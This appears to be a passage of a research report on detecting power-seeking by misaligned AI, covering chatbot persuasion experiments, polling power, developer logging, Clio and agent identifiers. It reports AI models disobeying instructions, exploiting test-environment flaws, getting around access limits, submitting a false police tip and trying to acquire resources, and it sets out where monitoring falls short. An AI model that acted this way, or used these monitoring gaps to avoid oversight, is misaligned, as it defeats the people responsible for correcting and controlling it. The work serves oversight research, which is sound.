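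Suppose investigators find 1,000 covert campaigns that use AI, and in two of them the AI is acting for itself. Suppose also that an AI's own campaign has a 50 percent chance of arguing for more freedom for AI, compared with 1 percent for a human campaign, and a 90 percent chance of showing no sign of a client, compared with 30 percent for a human campaign. If the two signs are independent within each group, a campaign that shows both has a 23 percent chance of being an AI's own.

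These figures are invented, and the signs probably aren't independent, because volunteers who campaign for AI freedom don't usually have a client. If 90 percent of human-run campaigns for AI freedom showed no sign of a client, the probability would fall to 9 percent.

A better sign might be a campaign that keeps adapting after its human operators are gone. If police arrested the known operators and the accounts carried on for months, responding sensibly to new events and changing their arguments, investigators would have good reason to ask what was running them. Even then, it could be a colleague the police had missed, or an AI agent still following the operators' last instructions.

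## Shifts in public attitudes and their causes

A persuasion-led bid that needs mass support has to change people's opinions. Pollsters might be able to measure that change without knowing its cause, even if the influence campaign hid its accounts from every platform. A coordination-led bid needs no such change, so finding one would help to tell the two routes apart. Whether polls could detect it depends on how far an AI can move people's opinions, how long the change lasts and how many people the AI reaches.

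### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 British adults recruited online. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models and then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points.

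Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before three real elections, with chatbots that each supported one of the two main candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. (A co-author gives the second figure as 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.) Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because most already had firm opinions of Trump.

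Lin and colleagues found that their American result was about four times as large as the effects measured in older studies of political advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with political advertising in a single survey. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some Americans to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds and others to talk to a chatbot. Both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. The video raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

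A video about the minimum wage failed to play, so for that issue Chen and colleagues adjusted a figure from an earlier study. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In November they tested four models, three of them newer than those in the first round, but didn't repeat the campaign video. Effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together, the two rounds had 19,145 participants. Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time people spent with them, since a typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot.

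These figures measure the share of people who support a policy, whereas the British ones measure average agreement, so a 15-point effect doesn't mean the same thing in both.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect fades within a month. A month after the British conversations, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment also lasted a month. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

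Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers, and found the AI models more persuasive. Five to ten months later, they questioned 2,782 of the participants again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

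An AI that needed lasting support would therefore probably have to persuade the same people repeatedly. A person who talks to a chatbot every day gives it many chances to do so, but only if their conversations turn to the relevant subject.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how often such chances arise. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people from among registered voters in three American states. After the participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers divided them into three groups for another eight:

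- For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- Another group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed support for a universal basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while a single open conversation changed it by 21 points.

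The main obstacle to hidden persuasion was that UBI often didn't come up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then gave all participants an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but by the end UBI had still not come up for 40 percent of the group. Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole result, though. On a more sensitive scale made from three questions, hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. Even if all of that came from the 60 percent who encountered the subject, the effect on them was only about a sixth of the open conversation's.

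A misaligned AI might persuade more effectively than this, because the researchers told their chatbot to mention UBI no more than once in a relevant conversation and used another model to remove some of the mentions that seemed forced. But an AI that pushed harder would be easier to notice. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments.

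### From one conversation to a whole country

If a conversation moves people by 10 points and 5 percent of adults have one, the national average would move by half a point. In a country with 50 million adults, that would take 2.5 million conversations, or 375,000 hours of people's time at nine minutes each. If 40 percent of the effect remained a month later, the national average would be only 0.2 points from where it started.

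The AI would have to reach 20 percent of the population to move the average by 2 points at once. It would have to reach more people if the volunteers in these experiments were easier to persuade than other people, and fewer if the people it persuaded then persuaded their friends. The experiments don't measure this kind of spread.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. A popular chatbot that is mediocre at persuasion could have a larger effect than a highly persuasive one that few people use.

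### What polls can detect

Suppose half the public supports a law that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and a pollster asks a random sample of 1,000 people about it. The standard error, a measure of how much the result varies by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. For the difference between two such polls, it is √2 times as large, or about 2.2 points. Even if nobody changed their mind, one pair of polls in twenty would differ by more than 1.96 times that, or about 4.4 points.

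Pollsters who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of size *d*, known as 80 percent power, would need this many people in each poll:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

| Real shift | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| Half a point | 157,000 |

With 1,000 people in each poll, the chance of detecting a real 2-point shift is about one in seven. Combining ten ordinary polls before the shift and ten after it would be enough to detect a 2-point shift, but not the half-point shift in the example above. Real polls also have errors that a larger sample doesn't fix, such as some kinds of people refusing to answer. If the same firm asks the same question in the same way each time, some of these errors should cancel out.

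A gradual campaign would eventually become visible if its effects accumulated. A shift of half a percentage point a month adds up to 6 points in a year, which two polls of 1,600 people would probably detect. But many other things could also change people's minds over a year.

### Why a shift doesn't identify its cause

Support for the shutdown law might fall because AI companies advertised against it, a popular politician opposed it, or people had come to rely on AI at work. It could also fall because of honest arguments that no AI had any part in.

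Suppose, using invented numbers, that public support falls by at least 2 points in 10 percent of ordinary three-month periods, 10 percent of those in which an AI is making a coordination-led bid, and 50 percent of those in which it is making a persuasion-led bid. Such a fall would be five times as likely under a persuasion-led bid as under a coordination-led one. But if the probability of a persuasion-led bid was 1 in 1,000 before the fall, it would rise only to about 1 in 200. Opinion polls could therefore help investigators identify the route once they had other reasons to suspect a bid, but would be a poor way to discover one.

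### Surveying the same people repeatedly

Investigators could learn more by surveying the same people several times and recording which AI systems they use. Most people give the same answer twice, so random variation obscures changes less. If the correlation between people's first and second answers were 0.8, detecting a 2-point shift would take about 2,000 people surveyed twice, instead of two polls of 9,800 different people each.

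The survey could also compare people who had discussed the law with a chatbot and people who hadn't. If 100 of the 2,000 respondents had, the survey would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 9 points among them. That effect would move the national average by less than half a point, which an ordinary poll would almost certainly miss.

People choose whether to talk to a chatbot. Those who are warming to AI may use it more, so their opinions might have changed without any persuasion. Asking about their views before they started using it would help, but the views of two people who agreed then could already have been changing in different directions.

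Small effects are hard to detect even without this problem. Velez and colleagues chose at random who received the hidden persuasion and asked participants about UBI in seven weekly surveys. Each survey had at least 2,300 respondents, and none showed a detectable effect.

### Comparing opinions around a model's release

A new model's release gives investigators a date on which opinions might start to change. If a developer released the model in one country a month before another, investigators could compare the change in opinion in each. This would remove the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as worldwide news about AI. The comparison would need four polls, one before and one after the release in each country, with about 19,600 people in each poll to detect a 2-point difference.

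The comparison assumes that opinion in the two countries would otherwise have moved together. The release might also bring advertising and news coverage that change people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found significant differences between Britain, the United States and India, so a persuasive model might affect two countries differently. An AI could also wait several months after its release before trying to persuade anyone.

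A developer could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which users got the new model first, then surveying both groups. The difference between the groups would show the effect of having the new model, but not which of its features caused that effect. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) similarly argues that when people talk to a chatbot in an experiment, random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to the conversation, which may differ from the effect of the quality being studied, such as civility. Users of a new model might become more favourable to AI because it argued for AI's interests, or because it was better at helping them with their taxes.

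### Auditing what chatbots say

Auditors could look for the arguments by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and recording which side its answers favour. In the UBI experiment, people whose chatbot argued for the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and people whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, or eighty in all, so about 2 to 4 percent of conversations would have mentioned the policy. At 3 percent, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that mentioned it.

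A single mention of UBI would prove little, because an ordinary chatbot might also bring it up when someone asks about unemployment. Auditors would need to compare many answers with those of an earlier or rival model and look for a consistent preference. They could also fact-check the answers. In the British experiments of 2025, the most persuasive setups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, four times the average, and about 30 percent of them were inaccurate. But Chen and colleagues found that telling models to rely on information didn't make them more persuasive overall, so a persuasive AI might not show this pattern.

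An AI that recognised the auditors' questions could also give them balanced answers. It would be harder for the AI to prepare for real conversations that users agreed to share. Even then, a consistent preference could come from the training data or the developer's instructions rather than the AI's own aims.

Audits and surveys are more useful together. If audits showed that the chatbot began arguing against the shutdown law in March, and surveys showed that support then fell only among people who discussed the law with it, persuasion by the chatbot would be a much more likely cause than general news.

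### Persuading only a few people

A persuasion-led bid for power might only need to win over a few officials who decide whether to restrict a model, or a few engineers who control its servers, rather than the public. If there were 50 such people among 50 million adults, a random poll of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including even one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention that misaligned AI systems could influence the people who audit them.

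Several limits on mass persuasion are weaker when the targets are people who write AI policy or maintain AI systems. They may discuss AI with a chatbot every day, so the AI wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up, as it did with UBI. The effect also wouldn't have to last for months if an official was due to make the decision the next morning.

In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI model. Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to keep a model running, and only three members are in favour. If each of the six opponents independently had a 48 percent chance of switching, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least two switched. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be 11 percent. The lower figure seems more realistic for officials who know the subject, have colleagues to consult and will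 have to defend their decision. The experiments, by contrast, recruited members of the public online and asked them about policies they had no power over.

Persuading a few people may achieve less than it seems. The *Memetic Cocoon* essay argues that colleagues who weren't persuaded could resist, and that a legislature or the public could overrule the decision. Persuading a few people is most likely to be enough when they can quickly do something that others can't easily reverse, such as letting a model copy itself to outside servers.

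Investigators would have to look for this kind of persuasion inside the organisations concerned. They could ask officials to keep their conversations with the model, and check whether people who changed their position had discussed the decision with it. An organisation could also choose at random which reviewers may talk to the model, but it would have few reviewers to compare. If eight of the ten reviewers who talked to it approved its release, compared with three of the ten who didn't, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. It might be safer to give the final decision to people who had never talked to the model, although they would probably rely on reports from colleagues who had.

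## What AI developers can see of their deployed agents

When an official discusses a decision with a chatbot, the company running the chatbot receives the conversation, just as the company running an agent's model receives the request to post an advert when the agent looks for an electrician. An AI developer may therefore have evidence of persuasion or coordination, and may also have the instructions that people gave the AI.

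### What a developer records

Customers who use a model on its developer's servers send each request from an account. The request usually includes the conversation so far and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the product. The model answers with text or with a tool call, a structured request for some action. A tool call to hire someone might name a job-posting tool, describe the work, and give an address and a fee. The customer's software carries out the action and sends the result back to the model.

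A developer may not know whether an agent's action really happened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Some agents were ordering cryptocurrency trades, but Anthropic couldn't determine whether the trades went through. It also believed that many apparent data thefts were tests. A developer that saw an agent hire ten people might likewise be looking at a simulation.

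Anthropic could examine each tool call together with the conversation that led to it, but it could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same agent session. Suppose a software company sells a shop-managing agent to 5,000 shopkeepers and sends all their requests through one account. If one of these agents advertised four jobs in four separate conversations, Anthropic might not realise that the same agent had posted all four. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but people overwhelmingly use it to write software.

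The instructions are especially useful for attribution. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a model inside OpenAI that was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its test environment so that it could open a public pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. Anyone who can see both the instruction and the pull request can tell that the model disobeyed, but an outsider who saw only the pull request would have no reason to suspect this.

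Developers may also have the model's written reasoning. In another case the institute describes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was trying to solve a cybersecurity exercise and needed an account on a software site. The account required an email address, which required a phone number, and the model tried and failed to get money for the number. It had written that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet, but then concluded that its surroundings were staged. That reasoning supports a more innocent explanation than the one its actions suggest, which is that it was gathering resources for itself. However, written reasoning isn't always a complete account of why a model acted.

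It is harder to tell from the records whether a person was in charge. Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls, and 73 percent seemed to involve a human in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. A monitor that made the same mistake could attribute an agent's own decision to a user.

Users will notice some problems, but many don't approve every step. Experienced Claude Code users let it work without manual approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, which suggests they are still paying attention.

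### What each route would leave in the records

| | Hiring and paying | Persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the record | Tool calls, often with a recipient, a place and an amount | Ordinary text |
| What the developer can check | Whether the user asked for the job | Whether the user asked for the argument |
| What happens elsewhere | A worker does the job | A reader changes their mind and acts on it |

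A coordination-led bid for power would leave a record of specific actions. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to keep the shelves stocked, and the agent rents a storage unit in another town and pays someone to install servers there. A reviewer could compare the instruction with the tool calls and ask the shopkeeper about the difference, without needing to know what the installer thought of AI.

Persuasion is harder to recognise because chatbots normally explain, advise and argue. If an official asks whether a model is safe to release, a reassuring answer might be honest, mistaken or part of a bid for power. The developer has a record of the answer but usually doesn't know how the official voted. A user who writes "you've convinced me" gives some evidence that the chatbot influenced them, but many people change their minds without saying so.

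Human propagandists are easier to catch by searching conversations than a misaligned AI would be, because they have to ask the AI for what they want. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic searched conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed involved general campaigning tasks that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material. A misaligned AI wouldn't need a written request to produce such material, but it might still need tool calls to publish it or email it to people. An email to a stranger could serve coordination or persuasion, so a reviewer would have to read it to find out whether it offered work or argued for a cause.

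### How records become alerts

The quickest alerts come from classifiers, programs that sort text or actions into categories as they arrive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access during the company's tests. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A similar classifier for deployed agents could hold a payment until someone checks it. But if an agent is trying to persuade someone, that person may already have read its argument by the time anyone reviews it.

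Other monitoring happens afterwards. A risk report from Anthropic lists offline automatic monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code, and monitoring of pull requests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal sources. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

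A developer running a search like this needs something specific to look for. It could easily list the web addresses of job sites, banks and cloud providers, which would help it find hiring and paying. Searching for phrases about AI rights would be less reliable, because a persuasive model can make the same argument in many different ways and many users raise the subject themselves.

If a classifier caught 40 of the 50 coordination-led bids in the earlier invented example of ten million accounts, and wrongly flagged one ordinary account in 1,000, staff would have about 10,040 alerts to check. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,670 hours, or a week's work for 42 people. A large developer could afford this, and its reviewers could use the users' instructions to help judge each alert. The checks would cost much more if the classifier produced that many alerts every day.

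Ordinary recruitment might cause many of the false alarms. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications. They suspect the personal information in these documents made the requests look like attempts to track people. An agent screening applicants for a café would handle the same kind of documents.

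### Clio and patterns across conversations

Clio is a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations without having staff read them all. It works in stages:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio turns each answer into a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, then groups the answers that are near one another.
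3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow so that analysts can explore them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, ten million would cost less than $5,000, so expense isn't the main obstacle to using such a system widely.

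To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a group. Safety investigations don't discard small groups, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts.

In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded they were working together and removed them. An influence campaign might show up the same way if dozens of accounts asked for posts about the same thing.

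Clio's grouping is better suited to finding many people doing similar things than one agent doing several different things, so it might miss a coordination-led bid that splits its work into parts. Requests to rent a storage unit, wire it and receive a delivery there have different meanings, so Clio would probably put them in different groups. The address would connect them, but Clio's summaries leave out private details, and it doesn't support analysis by geography.

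The difference is larger when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer handles ten million conversations and runs Clio on a random 100,000. If the model argues for its own preservation in one conversation in 1,000, the sample should contain about 100 examples. If a single agent hires 20 people over 40 conversations, the sample would contain, on average, 0.4 of those conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, even very serious ones, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

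Analysts would also have to ask the right question to find the persuasion. If Clio groups conversations by what the user wanted, a chat in which the model helps with a tax return and then praises AI rights would probably be grouped with other chats about taxes. Asking whether the model argued for anything the user hadn't raised would work better. But analysts would have to think of that question first, which limits Clio's ability to reveal dangers nobody expected.

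### How long detection takes

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The cases give some idea of how long a developer can take to notice what its model has done, though they aren't evidence of power seeking.

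According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

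That was 81 days after the tip. This includes the time taken to report the submission as well as to find it, so Anthropic may have found it sooner.

Another incident took longer to find. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July but missed a set that included this incident. It found the omission in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

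These delays may not apply directly to deployed agents. Anthropic could search its own test transcripts freely, but customers' conversations are private and far more numerous. On the other hand, the cybersecurity tests ran without some of the safeguards that released models have. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time during any of the incidents it examined from that summer.

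People outside the company running the model may notice first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models largely with its own AI-based defences, but the agent had already been active for days. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Workers doing lawful paid jobs for a misaligned AI would have less reason to notice anything wrong.

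An 81-day delay would give an AI time to rent premises, hire a few workers and start running servers. The delay would matter less for a campaign to change public opinion, which would probably take longer. But an AI that needed to persuade only a few officials before a vote could finish within a week.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That should prevent similar accidents in tests, but it isn't an option for most deployed agents, because their users want them to use the web.

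### Where the records run out

Developers have no logs from people who run models privately. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Somani and colleagues warn that people can use such models unmonitored and modify them with little oversight. Developers also couldn't monitor a copy that escaped to an outside server. Job sites and banks could still notice its hiring, and social media platforms could notice its posts, but if it persuaded someone in a private conversation, that person might be the only witness.

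An agent could also use models from several companies, planning with one, writing adverts with another and talking to recruits through a third. Each developer would have only part of the evidence, just as each job site might have only one advert. Clio can connect accounts at Anthropic but not at other developers.

Developers don't keep or search everything that passes through their own servers. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio excludes some trusted organisations with "zero retention" agreements, even from safety investigations. Such limits protect users, who tell chatbots about their health, work and families, but they also restrict what investigators can find later. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it still had the transcript, and a rule that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have removed it by May.

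Deleting an AI's logs hides persuasion more than it hides hiring. Banks and landlords keep their own records of payments and leases, but the developer may have the only copy of a private conversation. If an AI spent a year winning an official's trust and the developer kept only the last month of logs, reviewers might find only friendly advice.

Investigators may also be looking for human culprits and so miss a misaligned agent. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) assigns cases to "Generative Threat Groups", its name for actors it has observed abusing AI. This approach suits human criminals, but if a misaligned agent worked from an honest shopkeeper's account, there would be no abusive customer to find, and a review of the shopkeeper's own messages would turn up nothing suspicious. An AI that knew about a monitor might also change its behaviour to attract less attention.

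### Making agents identifiable

Some of these gaps would be smaller if outsiders could tell when they were dealing with an agent and which agent it was. Chan and colleagues (2024), whom Anthropic cites, assess how agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible.

An agent identifier would stay with an agent as it moved between services, like a car's number plate. If four job adverts on different sites and under different names carried the same identifier, an authority could connect them. It could then ask the developer what the user had told the agent to do. Identifiers would be less informative about persuasion, though they could reveal that one agent was posting from forty social media accounts.

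Signed web traffic would make identifiers harder to fake. Visa's protocol for shopping agents already relies on digital signatures, and other websites could check them too. A job site would then know that its client was a registered agent, and a social media platform would know that software was running an account, but neither would learn the agent's purpose. Signatures also wouldn't cover an essay that a user copied from a chatbot and posted by hand, or a private conversation with someone who knew they were talking to an AI.

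| Proposal | What it could expose about hiring | What it could expose about persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | One agent behind several jobs or payments | One agent behind several accounts |
| Signed web traffic | A client that is an agent | An account run by software |
| Linking requests into sessions | The steps from an instruction to a payment | Repeated attempts to persuade the same person |
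| Real-time monitoring | A suspicious payment before it goes through | An argument that nobody asked for, if a classifier can recognise it |

Identifiers and signatures therefore seem more useful against coordination-led bids for power, which require dealing with outside companies. Linking requests into sessions could help against both coordination-led and persuasion-led bids. This linking is still a gap, and Anthropic wants researchers across the industry to work on it in a way that protects privacy.

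None of this works well if agents can leave their labels off. RentAHuman, for instance, labelled even its programmatic postings as human. A site could refuse automated requests without a valid signature, but an agent could still use an ordinary web browser or have a human ally post the advert. A missing signature would still be more informative if most honest agents had one.

Developers could also report incidents more consistently. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the summer's disclosures varied in detail and asked what a standard form should include. The most useful entries for telling coordination-led from persuasion-led power seeking would be the instructions the agent received, every person it contacted and what it asked them to do. The form should also record the dates when the action happened, when somebody noticed it and when the developer told the people affected.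 The 81 days in Philadelphia would then be split into two periods, so outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had been slow to find the false tip or slow to report it.

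## Tests of persuasion skill

Developers can test how well a model persuades before anyone outside the company uses it, and can search its conversations for signs of persuasion after release. The test results are evidence about whether the model could gain power mainly by persuading people. Researchers measure persuasion skill in several ways, and a model that does well on one measure often does badly on another.

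### Written arguments, simulated listeners and people

The easiest tests to run score a piece of writing. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) describes one in which the model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive, and a program trained on human judgements compares the two versions. The score measures how persuasive the writing looks, because the test doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

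Other tests use a simulated listener, a second language model playing a person with an opinion. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations, including ones that would be unethical to try on people. But the result depends on the listener and the task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave ten models two such tests. ByteDance's Doubao model had the lowest success rate at reversing the listener's attitude (82 percent) but the highest at manipulating its vote (94 percent). The researchers attributed the high scores partly to listeners that agreed too readily. When they trained one small listener model to resist persuasion, its opinions shifted about 60 percent less.

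Experiments with people, like the studies of political persuasion described earlier, are the most realistic tests. But they are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically try to talk participants into anything seriously harmful.

All three kinds of test usually measure efficacy, or how well the model persuades people when it tries. Some researchers also measure propensity by counting how often a model uses a particular method, such as frightening people.

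### Google DeepMind's experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments that measured both efficacy and propensity. They recruited 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India to discuss one of three subjects with Gemini 3 Pro:

- In public policy, participants considered a national question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment.
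- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements. They could then ask to consult an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The charities, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

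About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side and never spoke to the model. For another third, in the explicit steering condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it to use manipulative techniques. In the non-explicit condition, the model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone.

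The results are odds ratios comparing each group that talked to the model with the group that read the cards. In finance, for example, 327 of the 502 people who initially preferred the other fund (65 percent) switched after explicit steering, as did 153 of the 435 who read cards (35 percent). The odds of switching were 327 to 175, or 1.87, after steering and 153 to 282, or 0.54, after reading cards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, although the share who switched less than doubled. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

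In the table, the first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Switched sides | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
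| Gave or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model generally changed opinions more than actions. Its clearest effect on how people used money was in finance, where 62 percent of participants staked some of their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52 percent after the cards. But those participants hoped to make a profit, whereas a persuasion-led bid for power would need something closer to donations from its supporters. For donations, the figures were 15 and 12 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

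The model did worst in health, though this may be due as much to the cards as to the model. The health cards, which were reviews from supposed users of the supplements, changed more minds than the cards on the other two subjects. Participants also found the model more repetitive when it discussed health.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled all participants, including those who only read cards, so the differences may partly reflect how willing people in each country are to donate or sign things, regardless of who asks.

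### Manipulative cues and success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on another group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering.

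Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as non-explicit steering, but little or no extra success. About 49 percent of the people who started on the other side switched under explicit steering and 46 percent under non-explicit steering, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who read cards, 31 percent switched.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, while attacks on another group and attempts to make people distrust their sources of information were associated with more change. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both the appeal and the failure to persuade.

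The researchers concluded that the frequency of manipulative behaviour does not consistently predict its success, but they counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. Instructions to manipulate may have helped in the health conversations, where 55 percent of opponents switched under explicit steering and 41 percent under non-explicit steering. The counts are also rough, because the model that looked for cues was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a set of difficult ones.

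Counting cues such as appeals to fear is a poor substitute for measuring how often a model changes people's minds. Training a model to stop frightening people would make it more honest, but might leave it just as persuasive.

### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Akbulut and colleagues tested one model. Finding the most persuasive of several models requires tests that agree with one another. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published automated methods, none of which uses human participants, and ran them on the same fifteen models. They reported in October 2026 that the methods mostly did not agree.

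They compared the resulting league tables using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's places in two tables and *n* is the number of models, then, as long as there are no ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose two tests rank five models in the same order, except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models have each moved by one place, so the sum of *d*², the squared difference in rank, is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

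One of the nine methods gave unstable results, so the main analysis uses the other eight. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the number of places that would typically separate a model's two positions in a ranking of fifteen models.

| Methods compared | Mean rank correlation | Typical difference in places |
|---|---|---|
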